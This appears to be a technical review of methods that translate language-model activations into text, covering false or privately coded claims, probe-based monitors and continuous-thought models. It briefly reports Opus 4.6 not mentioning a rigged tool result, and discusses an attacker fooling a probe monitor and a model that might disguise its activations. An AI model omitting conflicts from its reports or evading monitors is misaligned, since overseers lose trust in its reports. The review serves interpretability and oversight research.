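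Sampling several explanations and keeping the best doesn't solve this either. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar weakness from a line-up test, which compares the true account of an activation with alternatives. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts containing one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the true account with that of another activation increased the reconstruction error by 23.86 degrees, while replacing it with a fluent false account increased the error by 0.06 degrees.

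Geometry partly explains this. The false claims moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error. If a reconstruction is 10 units from the original and moves 1 unit at right angles to that line, it ends up √101, or about 10.05, units away. When reconstructions are this imperfect, a false claim can change the output noticeably while barely increasing its error.

### Private codes

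A claim can also be false but grounded, if the reader and the reconstructor have given a word a private meaning. To detect this, a researcher needs to know exactly what is true, so Dingeto built an artificial setting. He trained a small model from scratch on 120,000 stories that followed one template, with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending.

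In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The reader wrote that she was at a market carrying a mirror and would go on to paint and find a shell, and this explanation scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mia" | Yes | 0.01 | True but not grounded |
| "market" | No | 0.10 | Private code |
| "mirror" | No | 0.11 | Private code |
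| "paint" | No | 0.14 | Private code |
| "shell" | No | 0.00 | Invented, with no effect |

The clearest example is the activity "paint". The activation came before the story mentioned any activity, so the word could not have been reporting one. The reconstructor had learned to use it as a signal for something else.

Codes like these appeared in all five standard training runs, across this setting and a second one about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the stories, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

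Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on this reader's output. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded. A reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost those too, so the codes were specific to the pair that had trained together. An independent reconstructor that had learned from differently worded sentences gave nearly the same result.

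Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their Claude readers. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled the paragraphs and translated the text into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting the text to remove contradictions and cutting it to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information.

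The two findings are compatible, because the tests detect different codes. Paraphrasing would expose a pair that communicated through word order, punctuation or odd phrasing. It would probably miss the code in Mia's story, as would translation into French, because both would keep the market and the mirror. Anthropic's results are good evidence against codes in the phrasing, but they don't rule out false content words with a private meaning.

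It is harder to say how common such words are in readers for real models. Dingeto's stories used only 60 words for all five parts, which makes it easy for a reader and reconstructor to develop new meanings for them. He found something similar in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, where 48% of the words the reader stated were grounded but only 6% were true. For the released Qwen reader, however, only 2% of claims were grounded, and any private code would have to be among them. Even allowing for the test's low sensitivity, most of that reader's false details are probably inventions that the reconstructor does not use.

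The false warm start is an obvious case to test with the independent reconstructor. If the reader's false claims still scored highly with a reconstructor from the ordinary run, the score came from the theme and the correctly quoted last word. If the score fell sharply, the reader and the reconstructor it was trained with had developed a code.

### The reader's own reasoning

A reader can miss an answer that the activation contains. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B short arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = ", 50 at each level of difficulty, and had his reader describe the activation at the space after the equals sign. The reader gave the exact answer 46% of the time for one-digit answers, but never for two- or three-digit answers. Whatever the correct answer was, the reader mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15.

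The model might not have computed the answer by that layer, so Chalnev checked by training a linear probe on the same activations. The probe found the first digit of every two-digit answer, so the information was in the activations, but the reader's text contained that digit only 52% of the time. Some of those matches were probably luck, because many of the reader's usual guesses begin with a 1. Dingeto found the same gap in his marketplace stories, where a probe could recover some facts with 55% to 72% accuracy but the reader's text stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

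A reader can also make the opposite error and do the subtraction itself, which is harder to notice because the text is correct. An input-only baseline could also produce the 5, and Chalnev pointed out that nobody could tell from the description whether a reader had found an answer in the activation or worked it out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this kind of inference the most worrying difference between a reader and a simple probe. They also speculate that a reader is less able to add its own conclusions than the target would be if someone questioned the target, because the reader receives only one activation and the target has the whole context. This argument is reasonable for a long transcript but weaker for a prompt as short as the apples problem.

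One of their cases shows how to check whether an explanation is true. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with the answer 491 and gave it a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The reader's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that result. But the reader could have produced the same explanations by doing the sum itself. The team therefore used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the question, before the tool had returned anything.

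Oracles can also base false answers on the wording of the question. The team asked an oracle why the model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle produced a made-up reason about making a brand name memorable. The team found such false answers harder to spot than errors in unprompted explanations.

### Whether training makes explanations less truthful

Reconstruction training did not reduce false claims in the runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and two later studies of open models found that false claims became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect a reduction, since deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

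| Study | Target models | Judge | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Haiku 4.5 in the detailed analysis | Rate of false claims roughly flat |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | True claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsupported or contradicted content rose by up to 11 points |

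The target models are one likely reason for the difference. The readers begin as copies of their targets, and Opus 4.6 is far more capable than a model with seven to twelve billion parameters. Anthropic also used longer explanations for the Claude models. It used GRPO to train the readers for the open models, but hasn't said which reinforcement learning algorithm it used for the Claude ones. Any of these differences could matter, and no study has changed them one at a time.

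The amount of data is a weaker explanation. Zhang and Turner used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration and reached an FVE of 0.70 instead of 0.75. But Lek and colleagues reached about 0.75 and still found more unsupported content.

The judges also applied different rules. Opus 4.8 gave partial credit, skipped claims it couldn't check and scored nonsense as zero. Anthropic found that writing quality declined steadily during training, and Zhang and Turner's final explanations contain phrases such as "exerise combination to achieve a upper body exer-cise pattern". Some of the fall from 21% to 7.6% may therefore come from garbled claims rather than confident false ones. DeepSeek gave no partial credit and counted unsupported claims together with contradicted ones. For the released Qwen reader, Dingeto's judge rated 74.7% of claims false, while DeepSeek rated 92.6% unsupported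 or contradicted. The texts also differed, but a gap that large is a good reason not to compare percentages from different judges.

Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and their confabulation index. Half of that index counts writing defects rather than false claims. Both quantities change during training, so a correlation within one run doesn't establish that better reconstruction causes more confabulation.

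They do offer evidence for a narrower mechanism, in which explanations become more specific to the text as training proceeds. They compared pairs of nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge read the explanation of each text and answered a question such as "Who lent the book?" The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities it gave to the right answer was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start and later rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, so the explanations conveyed more of what distinguished one text from the other.

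As explanations become more specific, a larger share of their claims could be false even if the reader gets no worse at any kind of claim. At Anthropic's rates, 64% of thematic claims and 24% of detailed claims are true, so an explanation with equal numbers of each would be 44% true. If training raised the share of detailed claims to four fifths, only 32% of the claims would be true. This would explain how explanations can become both more useful and less accurate, but the published totals don't show how much of the rise in false claims it accounts for.

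The flat rate of false claims in Anthropic's runs and the increases elsewhere may both be accurate for the models tested. A developer who trains a reader for a small open model should expect the share of false claims to grow during reinforcement learning and measure it at several points, rather than assume that a higher FVE means a better reader.

### Testing an explanation of the apples problem

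Suppose a reader takes the activation at the question mark of the apples problem and writes: "A school word problem about Sarah's marbles. Five are left, and the model will double them." An auditor can start with the easiest tests and drop each claim that fails.

The auditor can reject the mentions of Sarah and the marbles by reading the prompt. The 5 isn't in the prompt, though it is the result of the subtraction, and she can't confirm from the prompt what the model will do next. So she runs the reader several times on this activation and its neighbours. If "five" appears in most of the explanations and "marbles" in only one, she has more reason to investigate the 5.

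She then changes "five" to "six" wherever it appears and scores the text again. Dingeto found that masking a claim's words gives almost the same result as writing a false alternative, so she could mask the word instead. If the score falls from, say, 0.84 to 0.76, the reconstruction depends on the word, but in Mia's story it also depended on "mirror". If the score falls by a similar amount with an independent reconstructor, a private code is unlikely.

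The reader may still have done the subtraction itself. To check, she can train a probe on activations from many similar problems to predict the number left before doubling. She has to choose problems in which the final answer doesn't determine this number, for example by varying the last step. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by reading the answer and halving it. If a well-trained probe can't predict the number, the reader probably worked out the 5 itself. If the probe can, the activation contains the 5, but the model may not use it.

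To test this, she can edit the explanation, as Anthropic's team did with the rhyming couplet, and change the 5 to a 7. If the model then answers 14, that is strong evidence that it doubles a stored number. If it still answers 10, the result is hard to interpret, because the couplet edits worked only about half the time.

Even a successful edit doesn't confirm every word of an explanation. When Anthropic's team changed "reward" to "penalty", Opus switched to odd numbers, and the team took the switch as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector might have acted like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty. The edit showed that the altered state affected the choice, but not whether that state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

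| Test, in order | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the claim with the prompt | That a claim about the text is false | Whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true |
| 2. Repeat the reading at nearby tokens and with new samples | That a claim is unlikely to be a one-off invention | That it is true, since habitual guesses also recur |
| 3. Change or mask the claim and score the text again | That the reconstruction depends on the claim | That the claim is true, or that an ungrounded claim is false |
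| 4. Paraphrase, shuffle or translate the explanation | That the score doesn't come from unusual phrasing | That the content words have their ordinary meaning |
| 5. Use an independent reconstructor | That the claim's effect isn't private to one trained pair | That the reader found the information and didn't infer it |
| 6. Answer from the prompt alone, then probe the activation | Whether the text is enough to produce the claim, and whether the activation holds the information | Whether the reader used that information, or the target does |
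| 7. Change the activation and run the target | That the altered state affects the target's output | That the explanation describes that state in the right terms |

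## Changing the objective, or changing the model being read

An auditor may need dozens of model runs, a new probe and a second reconstructor to check one sentence of an explanation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make readers more truthful during training. Most proposals change how training scores the reader, but one, RECAP, instead trains the target model so that its activations are easier to read.

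### Recovering the prompt and answering from it

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it failed to extract the information or extracted it but answered badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits these steps between two models, using a method called activation verbalization through preference optimisation (AVPO). The first model, the reader, is not given the question and tries to recover the source text from the target's activation at the last token. A separate frozen model then answers questions using only the recovered text. If that text correctly names Carl Reiner as the host of an awards ceremony and the answer names someone else, the second model made the mistake.

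The reader first trains on about 166,000 texts of up to 64 tokens, with the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss gives the host's name no more weight than the word "the", so a second stage scores whole recoveries with a reward:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures how well the second model answers a question about the gist, and D measures how well it answers a question about a detail. A judge marks both answers against the source text. A compares the names and numbers in the source with those in the recovery. It is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both texts. If the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024 and the recovery contains Alice and London, A is 2 × 1 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

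For each activation, the reader writes eight recoveries, and the software pairs the best with the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on these pairs with the loss

loss = − ln σ( β · [ ln (p(z⁺) ÷ p₀(z⁺)) − ln (p(z⁻) ÷ p₀(z⁻)) ] )

Here z⁺ is the better recovery, z⁻ is the worse one, p is the reader's current probability for a text, and p₀ is its probability before this round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the better text by 2 and lowers that of the worse text by 8, the loss falls to 0.31.

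DPO's comparison of the better text with the worse one is important. When Qwen3-4B read its own activations, fine-tuning on the better texts alone raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, while DPO raised it to 0.334. Repeating DPO for several rounds helped further. The table gives the average of the gist and detail scores, out of 1.

| Reader | Llama-3.1-8B as target | Mistral-Small-24B as target |
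|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| Universal activation verbalizer, best version | 0.492 | 0.433 |
| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, before DPO | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, after one round | 0.472 | 0.503 |
| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, best round | 0.624 | 0.638 |

Zhao and colleagues retrained the older readers on the same texts but did not include an NLA in the comparison. Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards and marked this test, which may favour AVPO, although its marks agreed well with GPT-4.1-mini's. The recovered texts also became repetitive. For the Llama target, the share of texts in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, DPO improved the answers but did not recover more exact names and numbers, and the score for these fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228.

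The strongest evidence of less invention comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of fictitious patients, a kind of text the readers had not trained on.

| Question about the patient | Three readers trained on questions | AVPO before DPO | AVPO after four rounds | Second model with no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Invented name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Age right within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
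| Correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but most of that improvement was there before DPO, probably because a second model reads the recovered text and can reply that no name is mentioned. DPO made the answers about age and sex worse, and the answers about sex were no better than those the second model gave without any text. The recovered texts also contain invented details. For a 17-year-old with chest pain, the version before DPO described a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node.

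AVPO is also a poor way to find out what the target has computed beyond its input, because every part of the reward compares the recovery with the source text. A perfect recovery of the apples problem is the problem itself, which leaves the second model to subtract 3 from 8. This setup is a human simulator by design. Mentioning the 5 would even lower the reader's reward. The prompt's names and numbers are Tom, 8 and 3, so a recovery that copies the prompt and adds "5 are left" lowers A from 1 to 2 × 3 ÷ 7, or 0.86. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* used almost the same two steps, recovering the text and then having a second model answer from it, as a control.

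AVPO can measure how much of the prompt an activation retains. An auditor usually has the prompt already, but might want to know which parts of it the model still retains at a given token. This would be most useful for long prompts, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

### Passing answers through a few concepts

Nobody can trace a sentence from an ordinary reader back to the part of the activation that prompted it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), at the research lab Transluce, narrow the search by putting a bottleneck between the activation and the reader. An encoder holds a list of 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in activation space. It scores every concept against the activation a, sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and turns what is left into a new vector for the reader:

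a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b are learned. If only two concepts were allowed instead of 16, scores of 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would become 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question and the reader doesn't receive the original activation, the concepts the encoder selects have to be useful for many questions.

To train both parts without labels, Huang and colleagues cut web text into stretches of 16 tokens. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, processes two consecutive stretches. The encoder reduces each activation in the second stretch to 16 concepts, and the reader uses them to predict the third stretch. They also added a loss term that pulls unused concepts towards current activations. Without this term, nearly a third of the concepts would have stopped being selected in the 72-million-token run they used for most tests. With it, over 90%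 stayed in use. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the reader on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

An automatic pipeline describes the concepts afterwards, as researchers do with sparse autoencoder features. The descriptions can fail to capture what a concept represents. In one example, the prompt implied that the user was a man, but the descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names Jeff and Luis.

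On questions about the user's age and gender, which Huang and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning, the new reader did about as well as LatentQA, although LatentQA received the whole activation. Huang and colleagues also tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked each reader what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick was a story about a dream, the new reader named the dangerous act half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On harder tasks, the bottleneck sometimes removed information the reader needed. When the trick split the dangerous act into separate words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the reader's success rate.

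In both cases the dangerous act was in the prompt, so a reader could have recovered it from there. Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test with the message "Hi." They added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to the target's activations and asked which concepts the assistant had in mind. The new reader named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target itself did.

The concepts can also help an auditor check a surprising answer. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the reader's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. This is weak support for the reader's answers, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and such a concept might be active on harmless requests too.

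The second case is more convincing. Llama often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and about 30% of the time the reader's output described Llama as considering times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrected this error, so date-related activity did affect the answer.

For the apples problem, an auditor could look for a concept that represents 5. If the reader answers "five" and no such concept is active, the reader probably did the subtraction itself. If one is active, the answer has some support, but the bottleneck doesn't stop the reader from guessing from "small numbers", "subtraction" and "fruit". Like a sparse autoencoder's output, a set of concepts also leaves out how the concepts relate. Huang and colleagues suggest that future encoders should represent those relations.

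More data may not be enough to improve the concepts. Their quality stopped rising between 72 and 144 million training tokens, and sparse autoencoders that were allowed 50 active features overtook them.

### Rewarding grounded claims

Only about 2% of the specific claims made by the released Qwen reader had a detectable effect on reconstruction. The obvious fix is to reward the reader for making more claims that do. Dingeto tried this in two ways, both of which scored each clause of an explanation for grounding. The first was to have the reader write several explanations and fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones. The second was to train it using GRPO, with the grounding score as the reward.

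Both methods raised the reward. He then repeated his earlier audit of individual claims.

| Threshold for counting a claim as grounded | Original reader | Fine-tuned on its best explanations | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

All of the differences are within the margin of error. Dingeto concluded from statistics on the texts that the readers had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. For example, if a reader writes "This is a school exercise. Sarah has some marbles." and only the first sentence affects the reconstruction, half of the units are grounded. If the reader instead writes "This is a school exercise in which Sarah has some marbles", the only unit is grounded, even though the text still mentions Sarah.

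A reward that resisted this trick could still give credit to a grounded claim that is false. In Mia's story, the reader would have earned full credit for "market" and "mirror", so the reward could strengthen a private code.

### Training the target to keep facts readable

Many of the facts that the Qwen reader got wrong were probably missing from the activation, and no change to the reader's reward can add them. Dingeto therefore first trained the target so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This made the activations less informative at every strength he tried. The reconstruction carries less information than the activation, so pulling the two together removes whatever the reconstruction lacks.

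His second method is RECAP, short for readable encodings via co-trained auxiliary predictors. The developer chooses some facts in advance and attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one of the target's middle layers. The target and the heads train together on

L = L(language modelling) + w · L(heads)

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second is the heads' error on the chosen facts, and w sets how much it counts. The correct values come from outside the model, so the target can't lower the second term by discarding information. Because the target and the heads could still adapt to each other, Dingeto measured success with new probes trained afterwards.

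In the artificial stories, the chosen facts were those mentioned before the point where he took the activation, such as the name, place and object. New probes recovered them perfectly in all five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 0.1%. A new reader and reconstructor trained on these activations stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. For example, the text now correctly placed Mia in a forest with a compass.

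But the reader still wrote that she would find an acorn, whereas the story later mentioned a bead. In a test on 400 stories, 706 of the reader's 800 claims about later events were false. RECAP had put the chosen facts into the activation but had not trained the reader to leave out facts that the activation did not contain.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M on ordinary text. He chose 64 content words, and the heads had to predict whether each had appeared recently and which, if any, was eight tokens back. The first row of the table gives the probability that a probe scores a word that is present above one that is absent; random guessing would give 0.5.

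| | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score for telling present words from absent ones | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the reader that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the reader stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that affected the reconstruction | 48% | 78% |

The typical probability fell by about 1% (0.010 nats), and the margin of error includes zero. With 512 words, it fell by 13% to 18% (0.14 to 0.20 nats). The first attempt with 512 words failed because each word was so rare that the heads got a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes found nothing extra in the activations. Giving the rare positive cases more weight fixed this.

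The reader conveyed only part of the information in the activations. At the same recall for words that were present, a probe had about 80% precision, compared with 44% to 63% for versions of the reader. Neither a reader with six times as many parameters nor a direct reward for stating true words improved the results. The share of words that affected the reconstruction was still 33 percentage points higher than the share that were true, down from 42, so the reader's text probably still contained false wording that the reconstructor used.

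Since the probe is more accurate than the text, Dingeto proposes using it as a monitor that checks the reader's claims against the activation. In the artificial stories without RECAP, the probe was confident enough to check only 37% of claims about earlier facts, and it caught 27 of 733 false ones. With RECAP, it could check all of them, and none of the claims was false.

He also tested on Pythia whether an attacker could hide a lie from the monitor. The attacker replaced a true word in an explanation with an absent one, choosing the word that best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have caused. The probe still ranked true words above the lies 95% of the time with RECAP, compared with 51% without it. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the 64 that the heads had trained on. The attacker could edit only the explanation,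 so the test doesn't cover a target that has learned to disguise its activations.

A fact can also be readable without affecting what the target does. When Dingeto altered the activations, the target's behaviour barely changed. Suppose a developer trained a head to predict the number of apples left before doubling. She would have to supply that number, such as 5, for every training problem, and the target would learn to store it. The explanation "The activation holds the intermediate value 5" would then be true, but the target might still reach 10 by recalling a similar problem. RECAP can therefore make an explanation correct by training the target to store information for the heads, but that explanation may not show how the target reasons.

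The facts also become harder to read if later training leaves out the heads. Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, though applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. All these results come from one author, mostly from single runs, and the largest model he trained this way has 160 million parameters. They don't show what drawbacks RECAP would have in a model hundreds of times larger, or whether such a model would keep using the facts it was trained to make readable.

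### Paraphrases and new reconstructors during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased, shuffled and translated explanations to look for private codes. A developer could make the same changes during training, by giving the reconstructor a paraphrase T(z) instead of the explanation z, so that the reward becomes

r = −‖h − AR(T(z))‖²

A reader could then gain nothing from odd phrasing or punctuation. Kantamneni, a co-author of the NLA paper, wrote in an online comment that adding such changes to training "seems reasonable to explore", which implies the team had not done it. Even if the changes worked, they would not remove codes in the content words, such as Mia's market and mirror.

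An independent reconstructor could deal with those. When Dingeto switched to one, far fewer claims were grounded in the parts of his stories that carried codes. If such a reconstructor supplied the reward, the reader would gain little from using private meanings. But he used it only to audit finished readers and reports no training run with it.

If the reconstructor keeps training on the reader's explanations, it can learn the code, but if it is frozen, it may give low scores to accurate explanations worded in new ways. The developer could periodically replace the reconstructor with one trained on other descriptions, but would have to train a large model each time.

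Paraphrasing the text or using another reconstructor would do little to reduce the most common errors in the released Qwen reader. If "Sarah" makes no difference to the reconstruction now, it will probably make none after either change, so training still wouldn't penalise the reader for writing it.

### What each repair needs

| Repair | Error it targets | Labels | Training access to the target | Content chosen beforehand |
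|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVPO | Invented or missing details about the input | Source texts, with questions a model wrote about them | No | No, but the questions favour some details |
| Concept bottleneck | Answers that nobody can trace to the activation | None for the concepts; known answers for fine-tuning | No | No, a model describes the concepts afterwards |
| Grounding reward | Claims that the reconstruction ignores | None, but a way to alter or mask each claim | No | No |
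| RECAP | Facts missing from the activation, and private codes | Correct values for every chosen fact | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrasing in training | Codes in the phrasing | None, but a model to paraphrase | No | No |
| Independent reconstructor in training | Codes shared by one trained pair | Descriptions from another source | No | No |

RECAP requires retraining the model, so an outside auditor who can only read its activations can't use it. A developer can use it only for facts she can already label, such as the words in a text. She has no comparable labels for whether a model is planning to deceive its user, and if she did, she could train an ordinary probe on them.

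## Reading models that reason without writing words

Continuous-thought models reason in a series of vectors instead of writing out their steps. Researchers usually train them on problems with written solutions, which give developers something close to a record of the model's thinking that they don't have for ordinary models. A separate model can then learn to match the vectors to the written steps. However, the continuous-thought model may not be following those steps, and sometimes it hardly uses the vectors at all.

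### How a continuous-thought model works

When an ordinary model writes a chain of thought, it reduces a last-layer activation of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single token before the next pass begins. A continuous-thought model skips this reduction. The software takes the last-layer activation h at one position and uses it to make the input vector at the next:

next input = g(h)

Researchers call each vector fed back this way a latent thought. A special token marks where the latent thoughts start. After a fixed number of them, another token marks the end, and the model writes its answer in words.

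The two best-studied designs are Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, and CODI, by Shen and colleagues. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions of both with six latent thoughts. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged. Training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, and each stage replaces another written step with a latent thought until no written steps remain. In CODI, g is a small trained network. Developers train two versions together, one that writes its reasoning and one that uses latent thoughts, and pull the latent version's hidden states at one key token towards those of the written version.

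Given the apples problem, either model would read the question, produce six vectors and write "10". If it follows the same steps as its training solutions, one of the earlier vectors holds the 5. The vectors also allow a much longer hidden computation. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers. With six vectors, a result can pass through all 12 layers seven times, for a total of 84, before the model writes a token.

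Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared both designs with models that answer at once and models that write out their steps. The table gives accuracy on school arithmetic and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about whether something belongs to a category, given many "is a" statements.

| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | Logic, GPT-2 Small | Logic, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
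| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

The main attraction is cost. On arithmetic, written reasoning took about 30 tokens per problem, while Coconut and CODI took 9 to 13.

A reader for such a model translates a short series of vectors, in order, instead of one activation that a researcher picked. The developers know where the reasoning is supposed to happen, and they can use the written solutions as labels. But an accurate translation of a vector helps an auditor only if the vector affects the answer.

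### Latent thoughts that make no difference

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how many latent thoughts a model needs by inserting the stop token early and checking whether the answer changed. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts. Models that write out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning tokens before their answers stopped changing.

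This was surprising, because earlier work had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by using its latent thoughts to search several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent thoughts, using the same training data for all three. On the logic puzzles, the Coconut models did equally well with and without latent thoughts, and the CODI models differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage over immediate answers shown in the table therefore probably came from training on the solutions, with the latent thoughts adding little or nothing when the model was answering.

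Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same contrast between tasks with GPT-2 Small. When they removed Coconut's latent thoughts, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on logic puzzles, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. CODI's accuracy stayed at 80.0% on logic and fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic. A reader that gave a detailed account of Coconut's search through a logic puzzle would therefore be describing vectors that barely affect its accuracy. Arithmetic is a better test for readers because the model needs at least some of the vectors for it.

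### Reading the steps through the vocabulary

A latent thought is a last-layer activation, which the model would normally convert into a ranking of words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe apply that same conversion to read the thought. This is the logit lens, without the usual complication that the activation comes from an earlier layer.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top word for Coconut's latent thoughts was 30 at one position, 40 at a later one and 70, the correct answer, at the end. The numbers 3 and 10 appeared among the top ten words just before the 30, and 5 and 8 just before the 40.

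To check this on many problems, they wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. It looks for each number in a known solution among the top ten words at some position, and requires the numbers used in a step to appear before its result. With Coconut built on GPT-2, the search found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take starting numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models seldom stored the starting numbers. For them, the search found a solution in 8% to 17% of correctly answered problems without taking numbers from the question, and in 65% to 71% when it could take them.

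Solutions borrowed from other problems were found only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five attempts, so the top ten words don't match arbitrary solutions. The comparison is less strict for the higher figures, because they count numbers from the question as matches. The true solution's starting numbers then match automatically, while those of a solution to a different problem usually don't. Wrong solutions made from the same question's numbers would have been a harder test. The vectors also rarely show whether the model is adding or multiplying, so the search ignores the operations.

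An auditor often won't have a solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a second search that doesn't need one. It treats the highest-ranked number at each position as the result of a step. It lists the calculations that could give that result from numbers in the question or at earlier positions, and tests each one by editing the question.

Suppose the top number at some position in the apples problem is 5. The search tries 8 − 3 as the step that produced it. If that is right, changing the 8 in the question to a 9 should change the 5 to a 6. The search makes three such edits for every candidate step, then links the passing steps into a chain that ends at the answer. In principle, it could also detect the other route to 10, because the vectors would show 16 and 6 instead of 5, and those numbers would change differently when the question was edited.

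The search covered 460 suitable problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when only one of three edits had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. Complete chains were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers. A missing chain could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable, even if nobody can say what went wrong.

The edits show that the number in the vector depends on the question in the expected way, but not that the answer depends on the vector.

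### Training a model to write out its own thoughts

The vocabulary search returns scattered numbers, and somebody has to assemble them. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, instead train the continuous-thought model to write a full explanation of its own vectors. Their method, self-explainable latent reasoning (SELR), adds two losses together:

loss = − (1/|a|) · ln p(a | question, thoughts) − (1/|c|) · ln p(c | instruction to explain, thoughts)

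Here a is the correct answer, c is the written solution, and |a| and |c| are their lengths in tokens. The first term rewards vectors that lead to the correct answer. For the second term, the same model receives its own vectors with an instruction to put them into words. It doesn't receive the question again, so the vectors have to contain everything it needs for the explanation.

The training that worked best for arithmetic has two phases. In the first, there is one latent thought per written step, and the model learns to explain each thought separately. Each step is twice as likely to come up as the one before, so the chances for a three-step problem are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In the second phase, the number of thoughts is fixed and the model explains all of them together.

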